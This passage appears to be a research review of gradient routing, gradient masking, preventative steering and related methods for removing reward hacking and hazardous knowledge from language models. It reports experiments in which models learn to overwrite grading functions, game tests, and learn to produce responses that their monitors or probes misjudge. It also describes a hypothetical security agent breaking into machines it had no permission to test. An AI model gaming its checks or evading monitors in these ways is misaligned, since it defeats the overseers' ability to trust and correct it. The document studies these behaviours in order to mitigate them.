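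*Inoculation Adapters* offers separate evidence that inoculation can work. Developers first train an adapter to produce an unwanted trait, keep it fixed and switched on during the main training, and then remove it. This suppressed the trait in all three experiments designed around traits that were hard to elicit with prompts. GRAFT did better than a fixed adapter in Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's effect. But GRAFT's forget adapter keeps learning throughout training, so it might simply inoculate better.

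Direct evidence for absorption is weaker. Absorption should make undetected hacks produce larger gradients in the forget adapter than in the retain adapter. However, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported when they ran exploratory tests in the toy environments.

### Do penalties usually fail?

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice. Their monitors were simple programmed rules, and all their reinforcement learning tasks ended after a single response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies penalties with more realistic monitors whose weaknesses nobody had designed. Wong also worked on the GRAFT paper.

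Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the grading function. The monitor was either a larger language model acting as a judge or a probe on the trained model's internal activations, and each setting was run with ten random seeds. With a simple penalty based on either monitor, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, and the trained models were not much better at programming than the original. Penalties can therefore fail even when the monitor hasn't deliberately been given a blind spot.

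For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The rewards help explain why. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and a flag subtracts 3. With a monitor that is 90% accurate, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, they earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. At this success rate, honest attempts earn more than hacks whenever the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%.

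A monitor with a consistent blind spot creates a different incentive, because a hack inside the blind spot always earns 3.5, however accurate the monitor is on other responses. Wong and colleagues found that models learned to produce responses that their monitor misjudged, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during training. More capable monitors were more robust. Responses that one monitor misjudged were often misjudged by others not used in training, so a second monitor may not reveal the problem.

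Penalties had done better in the researchers' earlier tests in this environment. With three runs per method, penalties kept cheating lower than screening did across a range of monitor accuracies, although they reduced programming skill slightly more. Screening is particularly weak when the monitor flags most responses, because the few hacks it misses then make up a large share of the responses that remain, and cheating can take over within a few steps.

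The later experiments, which had more runs, gave more complicated results. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating best, but they also increased the incentive to learn to evade the monitor. With the heaviest version of one type of penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Screening stopped the model from learning to change its internal activations to evade a probe, so Wong and colleagues now recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. The model could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no advantage when the monitor was a judge.

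Wong and colleagues made both kinds of monitor more useful by lowering the threshold for flagging, adding easier problems, and using either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In a medical advice task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, these changes reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without that loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge reduced the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Easier problems helped even without a monitor. The model learned to cheat in all the unmonitored runs on the hardest programming problems, compared with 60% of those on the easiest.

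Developers should therefore compare GRAFT with a carefully designed penalty or screening method, as well as with a simple penalty. Nobody has yet made that comparison using the same realistic judge.

The best monitor for one method may also be a poor choice for the other. Wong and colleagues recommend catching as many hacks as possible, even if this causes many false alarms. Their improved probe for medical advice caught 75% of hacks in a benchmark but also flagged 48% of other responses. Ward and colleagues' monitors missed hacks but were not designed to raise false alarms. If GRAFT used a monitor that flagged nearly half of all honest responses, those responses would train the forget adapter to do the intended task. The mechanisms that keep undetected hacks out of the retain adapter might then also keep useful skills out of it, and the developers would delete those skills along with the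 cheating.

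## Supervised training with incomplete labels

Exploration doesn't complicate supervised training, because researchers fix the examples in advance and the model trains on every unlabelled bad example. Researchers can then measure how well a few labels protected the rest of the network by deleting the removable part and testing what the model can still do.

### Children's stories and virology

Cloud and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in 2024. They trained small language models, with 28 million parameters, on 400,000 children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, and the researchers wanted a model that predicted those stories badly. Their procedure, called "Expand, Route, Ablate", adds removable neurons, routes selected words in the labelled stories to them, and then deletes those neurons. A few steps of training on other stories repair some of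 the damage from the deletion.

The researchers varied the share of tree stories that had labels and treated the unlabelled ones as ordinary stories. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering out the labelled ones did. This advantage remained after they retrained each model on 64 tree stories. When all the tree stories had labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

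Performance on all the other stories got worse, and the drop grew with the amount of data routed. Deletion alone did not cause this, since deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect. The researchers also worried that training had merely taught the original neurons not to predict words like "tree". But in preliminary measurements, the finished model did better than a reference model on the words that routing had targeted and worse on the others, the opposite of what they had feared.

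They then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on educational web pages. They routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, instead of labelling documents. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69), but a short period of training on general text repaired most of the general damage.

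In the original relearning test, the researchers retrained the model on two virology texts. Its virology loss stayed 0.182 above the starting value, compared with 0.032 for general text. A critic pointed out that the comparison was uneven because the model had recovered its general ability from many different examples but had seen the same two virology texts repeatedly. The researchers replaced this test with one in which they retrained the model on its ordinary training data, which includes some virology. Over 12 runs with different samples, general loss returned almost to its original value, while virology loss stayed about 0.1 higher.

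A difference of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct next word about 10% less probability on average. This is some evidence of localization, but the model had clearly not forgotten virology. In the original test, the increase was still 0.171 when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so routing a few words had affected how the model learned others.

They saw something similar in a 303-million-parameter model when they routed predictions of the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. The words whose output vectors were closest to that number's direction included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". But related place names tend to have similar vectors in ordinary language models too, so this is weaker evidence that routing one word caused the others to be localized there as well.

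### How many labels can be missing

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels more precisely, using selective gradient masking, a method that relies on the parameter masks described earlier. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish, and they varied the share of Spanish stories that were unlabelled.

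A filtered model learned a good deal of Spanish even when the filter missed only a few stories. Selective gradient masking kept out more Spanish than filtering at every nonzero rate of missing labels. To express the difference, the researchers defined leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish text in training}}$$

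With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or parts of words). After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of labels missing, whereas filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition.

These figures may be somewhat too low. After deletion, a network can assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which makes its loss look worse than its knowledge would justify. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in most of their results on the two languages by fitting a small adjustment to the output, but they left it out when they measured leakage so that model sizes would be simpler to compare. The figures may also be low because two languages are unusually easy to tell apart.

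The method reduced performance here too. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

In a second experiment, labels were missing for a more natural reason. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to find biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, but the classifier gave them other labels. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

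Shilov and colleagues made the losses easier to interpret by calculating how much less computation an ordinary training run would need to reach each one. A 95% penalty on biology means that the model's loss on biology is about the same as an ordinary model's after 5% of its training.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
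| Penalty on related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |
| Biology tokens needed to relearn | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the saved computation to train on other articles. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter. But a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science is large. If unlabelled biology collected in the removable part, some useful medicine probably did too. The researchers found similar trade-offs when they tried to remove military history instead.

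Part of the effect on biology came before the deletion, because the complete network had not learned much biology. Its penalty on biology was already 85%, presumably because one attention head and 64 neurons per layer had to learn nearly all of the subject. A version with 256 removable neurons per layer and looser masks had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after it, with general knowledge almost unaffected. This version removed less biology than filtering did, but it is better evidence of localization, because the network had learned the subject and then lost most of it.

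To test relearning, the researchers trained all of each model's parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 92 million biology tokens after selective gradient masking, but only 13 million after a standard unlearning method, which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted subject.

A model that is worse in general might relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the general knowledge of the model trained with selective gradient masking. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

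### Separate modules and larger models

The loss of general ability may be avoidable. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module to each layer for each of several sensitive subjects, alongside a core that is always on. They wanted to serve different users from one model, for example by switching on the virology module only for approved laboratories. In an 800-million-parameter model, they used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

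They report results as compute ratios, where 0.6 means that a model does as well on a subject as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. When only half the training data had labels, the ratio for subjects they had tried to remove was 0.60 with their modular network. It was 0.85 with filtering, and also 0.85 when they trained a LoRA adapter for each subject on top of a model that had seen only the other data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as ordinary text, while the modular network ran and updated every module on it.

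The fully labelled experiment includes a similar test. Text on a sensitive subject always updated that subject's module, but in the 800-million-parameter model it also updated the core about half the time. With the virology module deleted, the model was still about as bad at virology as one trained on filtered data. The core had trained on a lot of virology text without learning much virology, as one would expect if an active module limits how much the rest of the network learns about its subject.

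Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models had lower compute ratios on removed subjects and kept their ability on the others. The same happened with filtering, so this advantage is not specific to routing. The researchers suspect that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger one learns more subject-specific information.

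These runs had complete labels, so they don't show how missing labels affect large models. Shilov and colleagues have some evidence on this. Leakage fell steadily as they increased model size, but their largest model in that test had only 64 million parameters, and they kept the number of removable neurons fixed as the models grew. They contrast this trend with a finding that the number of harmful examples needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of mislabelled data, filters would have to be more accurate for larger models.

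### A tendency to hack

All these experiments remove knowledge, which is a capability rather than a motivation. The supervised experiment by Ward and colleagues comes closest to removing a motivation. Its model, with 32 billion parameters, is also much larger than the others.

Ward and colleagues used Terminal Wrench, a collection of 331 programming tasks with automatic graders that an AI agent can fool. It includes records of leading models working on the tasks, some honestly and some by reward hacking. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a set of records in which half showed reward hacking. They labelled a random 20% of the hacking records, so about 44% of the unlabelled records showed hacking.

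As in the reinforcement learning version of GRAFT, labelled records updated only the forget adapter and unlabelled records updated both adapters. However, a random 1% of the unlabelled records updated only the retain adapter. Some of these records showed hacking, which the researchers considered acceptable because in supervised training a small lapse cannot lead the model to produce more bad examples to train on.

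The models were tested on 99 tasks kept out of training. In one version, a long prompt told the model to look for ways to pass the grader without doing the work. A second language model judged whether each attempt was a hack.

| Training | Hacking with the prompt | Hacking without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | Under about 5% |
| Perfect filtering of hacks | About 30% | Under about 5% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 80% | Under about 5% |
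| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 0% | Under about 5% |

With the prompt, the GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Ward and colleagues read its 99 attempts and found that it never tried to hack. This suggests that the model's disposition changed, since a model that had lost only the skill would probably have tried and failed. The true rate of hacking attempts could still be as high as about 3%, and each method was trained only once, so another run might have turned out differently.

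The results without the prompt are much less clear. Only two methods, training on everything and leaving out just the labelled hacks, led to hacking rates above about 5%. The version without routing stayed below that level and solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. On this evidence, routing made little difference to the model's behaviour when nobody asked it to cheat. Its benefit appeared under the prompt, which brought out a tendency that ordinary testing had missed.

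A rate of zero is also not clearly desirable. The prompt described the work as authorized testing in an isolated environment, so a model that ignored the prompt was disobeying a fairly legitimate instruction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a propensity.

A hacking rate of zero is lower than absorption alone would explain. If the forget adapter absorbed every unlabelled hack, the retain adapter would learn only from honest work, and the model should hack about 30% of the time, like the one trained on perfectly filtered data. Something else seems to have pushed the retain adapter away from hacking.

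A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Out of 100 training records, 10 are labelled hacks, 40 are unlabelled hacks and 50 are honest. Suppose the model with both adapters on gives hacking a probability p, and each record pushes the log-odds of hacking up or down by the gap between p and what the record shows. Labelled hacks count double for the forget adapter and not at all for the retain adapter. Leaving aside the 1% of records that train the retain adapter alone, the total pushes are

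$$\text{retain: } 40-90p \qquad\qquad \text{forget: } 60-110p$$

At first p is low and both adapters learn to hack. The combined probability stops rising at 0.5, where the pushes are −5 and +5. From then on, the forget adapter keeps moving towards hacking and the retain adapter moves away from it, while the whole model's behaviour stays the same. If training lasts long enough, deleting the forget adapter leaves a model that is less likely to hack than the original.

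This would be good news for developers who want to remove a tendency, but it would also make the result weak evidence for absorption. The calculation leaves out a lot. For instance, a fixed adapter that had already learned to hack should create the same kind of opposition, yet GRAFT did better than such an adapter in this experiment.

### Evidence for and against absorption

The best evidence for absorption is that three groups, using different masks and data, found that routing removes more than filtering when labels are missing. The earlier comparison with DEMix layers also suggests that the removable part must run on unlabelled examples to protect the rest of the network.

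But deleting the removable part would lead to the same result whether that part had received a larger share of each update (absorption) or each update had been smaller (inoculation). Comparisons with filtering therefore cannot distinguish the two.

Shilov and colleagues tried to observe absorption directly by measuring gradients in their bilingual model. They gave the trained model new stories without labels or masks and calculated how strongly each story would change the two groups of parameters, relative to their size. Spanish stories mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, and English stories mostly changed the rest. They conclude that absorption occurs, as Cloud and colleagues had proposed.

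The measurement supports a narrower conclusion because the model had trained with perfect labels. It had never seen an unlabelled Spanish story that could teach the other parameters Spanish. The test therefore shows where an update would go once the languages are separate, but not whether they stay separate when many labels are missing. Spanish stories also updated the parameters reserved for English almost as strongly as English stories did. That is hard to reconcile with a leakage of 1% or 2% unless the direction of the updates matters more than their size, as the researchers suggest.

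Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation in their toy environments, but this is only weak evidence against absorption because they did not publish the details of those tests. The result could also reflect a real difference between knowledge and tendencies. Spanish text contains many words that only the part of the network that models Spanish can predict, whereas a record of cheating consists largely of the same commands and code as honest work. Roland and colleagues attribute their result with half the labels to absorption, but say they have not investigated this explanation directly.

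An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the removable part switched on for unlabelled examples but letting those examples update only the rest of the network. Inoculation would work much as before because the removable part would still learn from labelled examples, but that part could no longer absorb updates from unlabelled ones. If deleting it then left much more of the unwanted behaviour than with ordinary routing, absorption would explain the difference.

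### Which labels were missing

In the tests on tree stories, Spanish and Terminal Wrench, the labelled bad examples were a random sample of all the bad examples. The labelled fifth of the hacking records therefore contained roughly the same mix of tricks as the unlabelled four fifths, so training a removable part on it covered every common kind of hack. Ward and colleagues list the random labelling as a limitation, since realistic labelling errors depend on content.

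The Wikipedia and virology experiments are closer to real gaps in oversight because their labels are not a random sample. The biology in a medical article differs systematically from the biology in an article about cells, and 20 words are a very selective sample of virology. Routing still had a broader effect in both cases, though it was modest in the virology model. Both experiments concern knowledge rather than motivations, so no supervised experiment here combines a motivation with labels that miss whole kinds of bad behaviour. The main evidence on that combination is still the reinforcement learning tests, which are harder to interpret because of exploration.

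Researchers have paid much less attention to false positives, which are harmless examples labelled as unwanted. Shilov and colleagues varied the share of English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish. Their method kept out more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all of it, and the advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. The method usually did worse than filtering on English, especially when the labels were most accurate. But the errors were random, and a tenth of the English stories always had correct labels and were used to train the permanent part of the network by itself.

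Real classifiers make mistakes that are harder to handle. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering out everything it flags would also discard the 56% of flagged documents that are harmless. Routing could lose even more, for the same reason that false alarms could make a GRAFT model lose useful skills.

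## Finding motivations in networks without labels

Gradient routing needs labels during training, but developers with sparse feedback lack reliable ones. They would not need these labels if ordinary training already put each motivation in an identifiable part of the network, because they could find the part that holds an unwanted motivation after training and switch it off.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

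*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

In about 5,200 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner forked, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should not matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The agent seems to have had two goals and to have pursued the cheese more often when it was visually close.

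About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected images of these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with values recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% figure would be zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese. The contrast was smaller across every open square in 30 mazes, where activations from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average and activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by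 0.88%.

The researchers could also redirect the agent. Setting one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. They measured control by the average probability of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those rates, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively.

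The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the route between its starting point and the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have tracked cheese in other ways that the researchers had not found.

These edits seem to have affected the agent's perception of cheese more than its motivation to reach it. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it usually made the agent behave as if the cheese were not there, and the same vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more. In Cloud and colleagues' terms, detecting the cheese is a capability, and whatever makes the cheese influence the agent's next move is the disposition.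 Deleting the 11 channels would probably make the agent worse at detecting cheese rather than make it ignore cheese it detects.

The top right corner was the misgeneralized goal, so it was the one developers would want to remove. Adding a similar vector for that corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

### Plans, keys and cows

Later studies of game-playing agents have located some internal representations much more precisely, though not always representations of goals. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on an agent's activations. The classifiers could predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box from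 it, and editing this internal plan steered the agent.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels in a similar network hold the plan directly. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what those channels stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's next move in 88% of attempts.

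This is strong evidence that training can put a function in an identifiable place in a network. But the function is planning, and every plan in Sokoban serves the same goal. The study did not identify a component that makes the agent try to get boxes onto targets.

An agent with several targets gives a better test. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, with no separate channels for each, and their activation level indicated which object the agent was pursuing. Strongly negative values marked areas it still had to visit, and these values rose towards zero as it collected each object.

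In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, probably because the higher values resembled a later stage of the game. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key, but only 52% of the time. The researcher trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split activations into more distinct features, but did not find a separate feature for each object. Developers could therefore redirect this agent, but they could not stop it from pursuing the green key by deleting a "green key" component, because there doesn't appear to be one.

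*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a failed attempt to find goals in an agent's activations. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used for language models, with about 5 million parameters, and it played Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game. Classifiers trained on its activations could predict its likely goals, but classifiers trained on the raw game state predicted them just as well. Steering the agent with the directions learned by the activation classifiers did not change what it pursued.

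Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, and then copied some of the changed weights into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. The researcher interprets this as strengthening particular reflexes rather than aiming a general planner at a new goal. Finding these weights required training on the new goal with an accurate reward, which developers lack when feedback is sparse.

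### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

In language models, researchers more often look for directions than for channels. A direction is a particular pattern of change across all the activations in a layer. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions linked to character traits such as sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language:

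1. A language model answers questions that invite the trait, first with a prompt to display it and then with a prompt to avoid it. A second model discards answers that don't fit.
2. Researchers run both sets of answers through the model they are studying and average its activations at each layer.
3. They subtract one average from the other.

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anti-trait}}$$

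Developers can then monitor how far the model's activations lie along v, or subtract v while the model is in use. Preventative steering instead adds v only during training. At each position in the text, it changes the activation h in the chosen layer to h + εv, where ε sets the strength.

Adding an unwanted trait during training can prevent the model from learning it, because training then has less to correct. Suppose a model's activation along the trait's direction is 1, and the model would fit the training data best at 4. Ordinary training pushes the activation up by 3. If the added vector supplies those 3 units, training leaves the model's own activation at 1. If the vector supplies 5, the total is 6, and training pushes the model's own activation down to −1. In that case, once the developers remove the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

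Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers full of malicious advice, and a language model then scored the trained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 without a defence and 33.3 with preventative steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, and steering with a sycophancy vector left 95%, so the vector's direction matters.

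Steering could also reduce a trait the model already had. When a model that was already strongly "evil" was trained further, preventative steering left its score for that trait 61 points lower than training without a defence. The inoculation prompts used for comparison made a difference of only 0.7 points.

A stronger vector lowered the score in the first experiment to 2.8, but strong steering also blocks harmless habits. Grant and colleagues measured this by writing all the malicious answers in capital letters. The trained model wrote 99% of its text in capitals without a defence, and about 51% with steering at the strength that gave a score of 33.3. The method also worked badly for some traits, such as a tendency to make things up, where it lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

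An experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that a trait is not stored in its persona vector. They trained the model on the malicious answers without steering and removed the part of the training signal that lay along the "evil" direction at every layer. The model became about as malicious as before, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. When they reversed that part of the signal, the score stayed at 0.5. Pushing along the direction therefore strongly affects whether the model learns the trait, but the model can also learn it without any such push.

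Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, reached a similar conclusion about steering models in use. In the two cases they studied, effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the normal change in the model's activations when it switches between the tasks. Vectors the size of the normal change did little. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism the model normally uses.

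### Directions for reward hacking

A direction can still be useful without being the mechanism. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them. They built a direction from passages in 24 earlier attempts, contrasting those where the model was hacking with those where it declined to. They then capped the activations along this direction:

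$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\, v$$

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, p is how far the activation h lies along it, and τ is a threshold. Capping leaves h unchanged when p is below τ. It reduced cheating to 3% or less and did not significantly change how many ordinary problems the model solved.

The direction may represent something broader than a coding trick. When the researchers steered towards it while the model wrote short stories, the main characters lied more often. Steering away from it made them lie less often, but the effect was weaker. However, prompting the model with written principles against reward hacking reduced cheating to 2% without any steering. The researchers expect such prompts to lose their effect over long tasks, which would favor steering, but they studied only one model.

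This method needed another language model to label passages as hacking or declining, and the team checked those labels against human ones. Ward and colleagues also needed attempts sorted into hacks and non-hacks to build their preventative steering vector, so neither result shows that a direction can replace labels.

### Vampires against werewolves

A July 2026 blog post, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, describes an attempt to use directions instead of labels for gradient routing. The researcher trained Qwen3-4B on Wong and colleagues' programming problems, where the model could cheat by overwriting the grading function. The researcher derived the direction from about 20 pairs of solutions, each containing one cheating and one honest solution. During training, an answer far enough along the direction would update only a removable adapter.

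The trained model hacked on 32% of test problems without routing and on none with routing and deletion. But a direction built from text about vampires and werewolves also reduced hacking to zero, and even a random direction reduced it to 9%.

The cause was a shortcut the researcher took to fit the experiment on a single graphics card. For the first 30 steps, each batch combined about 28 of the model's own answers with four ready-made hacks, but no matching ready-made honest solutions. Any direction that separated the added answers from the model's own would therefore also separate hacks from honest work, and apparently almost any meaningful direction could do so. Without the vampire control, the result would have looked like a success for label-free routing.

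The researcher then collected hacks and honest solutions that the model had produced itself, and tested how well directions could tell them apart. The score combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that really are hacks, with recall R, the share of hacks that get flagged:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

It gives precision more weight because routing can tolerate some missing labels. A perfect classifier scores 1.

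| Where the direction comes from | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | Vampires against werewolves | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients of the weights | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Output of the adapter | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

No label-free direction classified hacks reliably. The best score was 0.45, which a classifier would get if it caught half the hacks and 44% of its flags were correct. In the gradients, the vampire direction did better than the hand-written pairs. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, so part of the problem is that a single direction is too simple a classifier.

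These results are compatible with those of Meek and colleagues, who used labels, a larger model and a direction that only had to reduce hacking when the model crossed a threshold. Routing needs a more accurate direction, because each honest answer the direction flags trains the part of the model that developers will delete.

### Starting two adapters from opposite directions

The last experiment in the post dropped the classifier and changed only the starting point of training. The researcher initialized one LoRA adapter from the hack-minus-honest direction and another from the opposite direction, then trained both on every answer. If the first adapter already responded to hacks, absorption might cause it to take up most of what the model learned about hacking.

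With both adapters on, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting the hack adapter to its starting state cut the rate by about 63%, to 0.195, and the model then solved 17% of problems honestly. Other starting points that left the whole adapter in place did not prevent hacking.

The most informative control swapped the signs, so deleting the same adapter should have removed honest work and left the hacking. Instead, the remaining model hacked at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15% of problems. Both figures are close to those in the main experiment, and a test on 32 prompts cannot reliably detect differences this small. The researcher sees some effect of the sign, but much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of what training had added.

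These runs also lasted only 30 training steps, with about 32 answers per step. They used LoRA adapters, which Ward and colleagues found to separate behaviours less well than added neurons. A larger test might give a clearer result in either direction. Initialization is an interesting idea for reducing the need for labels, but there is little evidence so far that it can replace them.

### Looking afterwards or assigning a place beforehand

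Looking for a motivation after training can cover tendencies that a model already has, including those from pretraining, whereas Ward and colleagues' adapters can capture only what the model learns after they are added. It also leaves training unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the model's skill unless developers decide to intervene.

The main difficulty is knowing how much of the motivation one has found. Mini and colleagues could estimate this by putting real cheese on a square and comparing the result with that of their edits. Developers who suspect that a language model has a hidden motivation have no such comparison. The agent with several keys also suggests that there may be no separate part to find, since nothing in its training favored keeping its goals separate.

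Gradient routing provides that reason. Developers choose the removable part in advance, so they don't have to search for it, and they can test it directly. Ward and colleagues ran their model with only the forget adapter on and with only the retain adapter on, and concluded that the hacking was entirely in the forget adapter by the end of training. But they needed a monitor that could detect at least one common kind of hack while the model was learning it.

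Directions reduce this need for labels but don't remove it, because someone still has to describe the trait or write the pairs of cheating and honest solutions. That is much less work than labelling thousands of training episodes, and people can do it before training starts. But directions don't help find a motivation nobody has thought to look for, unless a direction built from known cases also covers unknown ones.

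## What can be separated, and how removal is tested

Deleting part of a network removes a motivation only if training confined the motivation to that part. Cloud and colleagues expect the main difficulty to come at different stages for capabilities and for dispositions:

| Target | During training | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | Hard to confine, because other skills depend on it | Easy, because developers can retrain what remains |
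| A disposition | Probably easy to confine | Hard, because the rest of the network has to handle unfamiliar situations and retraining may bring the disposition back |

The "easy" entries are speculation, and Cloud and colleagues describe their definitions of the two terms as informal.

### The security researcher and the hacker

Their example is computer security, where researchers and hackers need many of the same skills. Suppose developers train an agent to find and report weaknesses in a company's machines. It earns +1 for every protected file it reaches, even on machines it has no permission to test. A monitor catches some of the unauthorized break-ins.

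To remove the skill of writing exploits, the developers might use the break-ins they caught to train only a removable part of the network, hoping that the skill will be concentrated there. But authorized tests teach the same skill, and they also train the part the developers want to keep. If the developers use the authorized tests to train only the removable part too, deleting it leaves an agent that can't do security research. If they do remove a capability cleanly, they can then freeze the part of the network that encodes the input and train new layers on top of it, because those layers can't recover information that the encoding lacks.

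The developers can remove the disposition without removing the exploit-writing skill. The removable part only has to learn to favour breaking in over asking for permission. But the developers may then learn very little from training about how the rest of the network would behave without that part.

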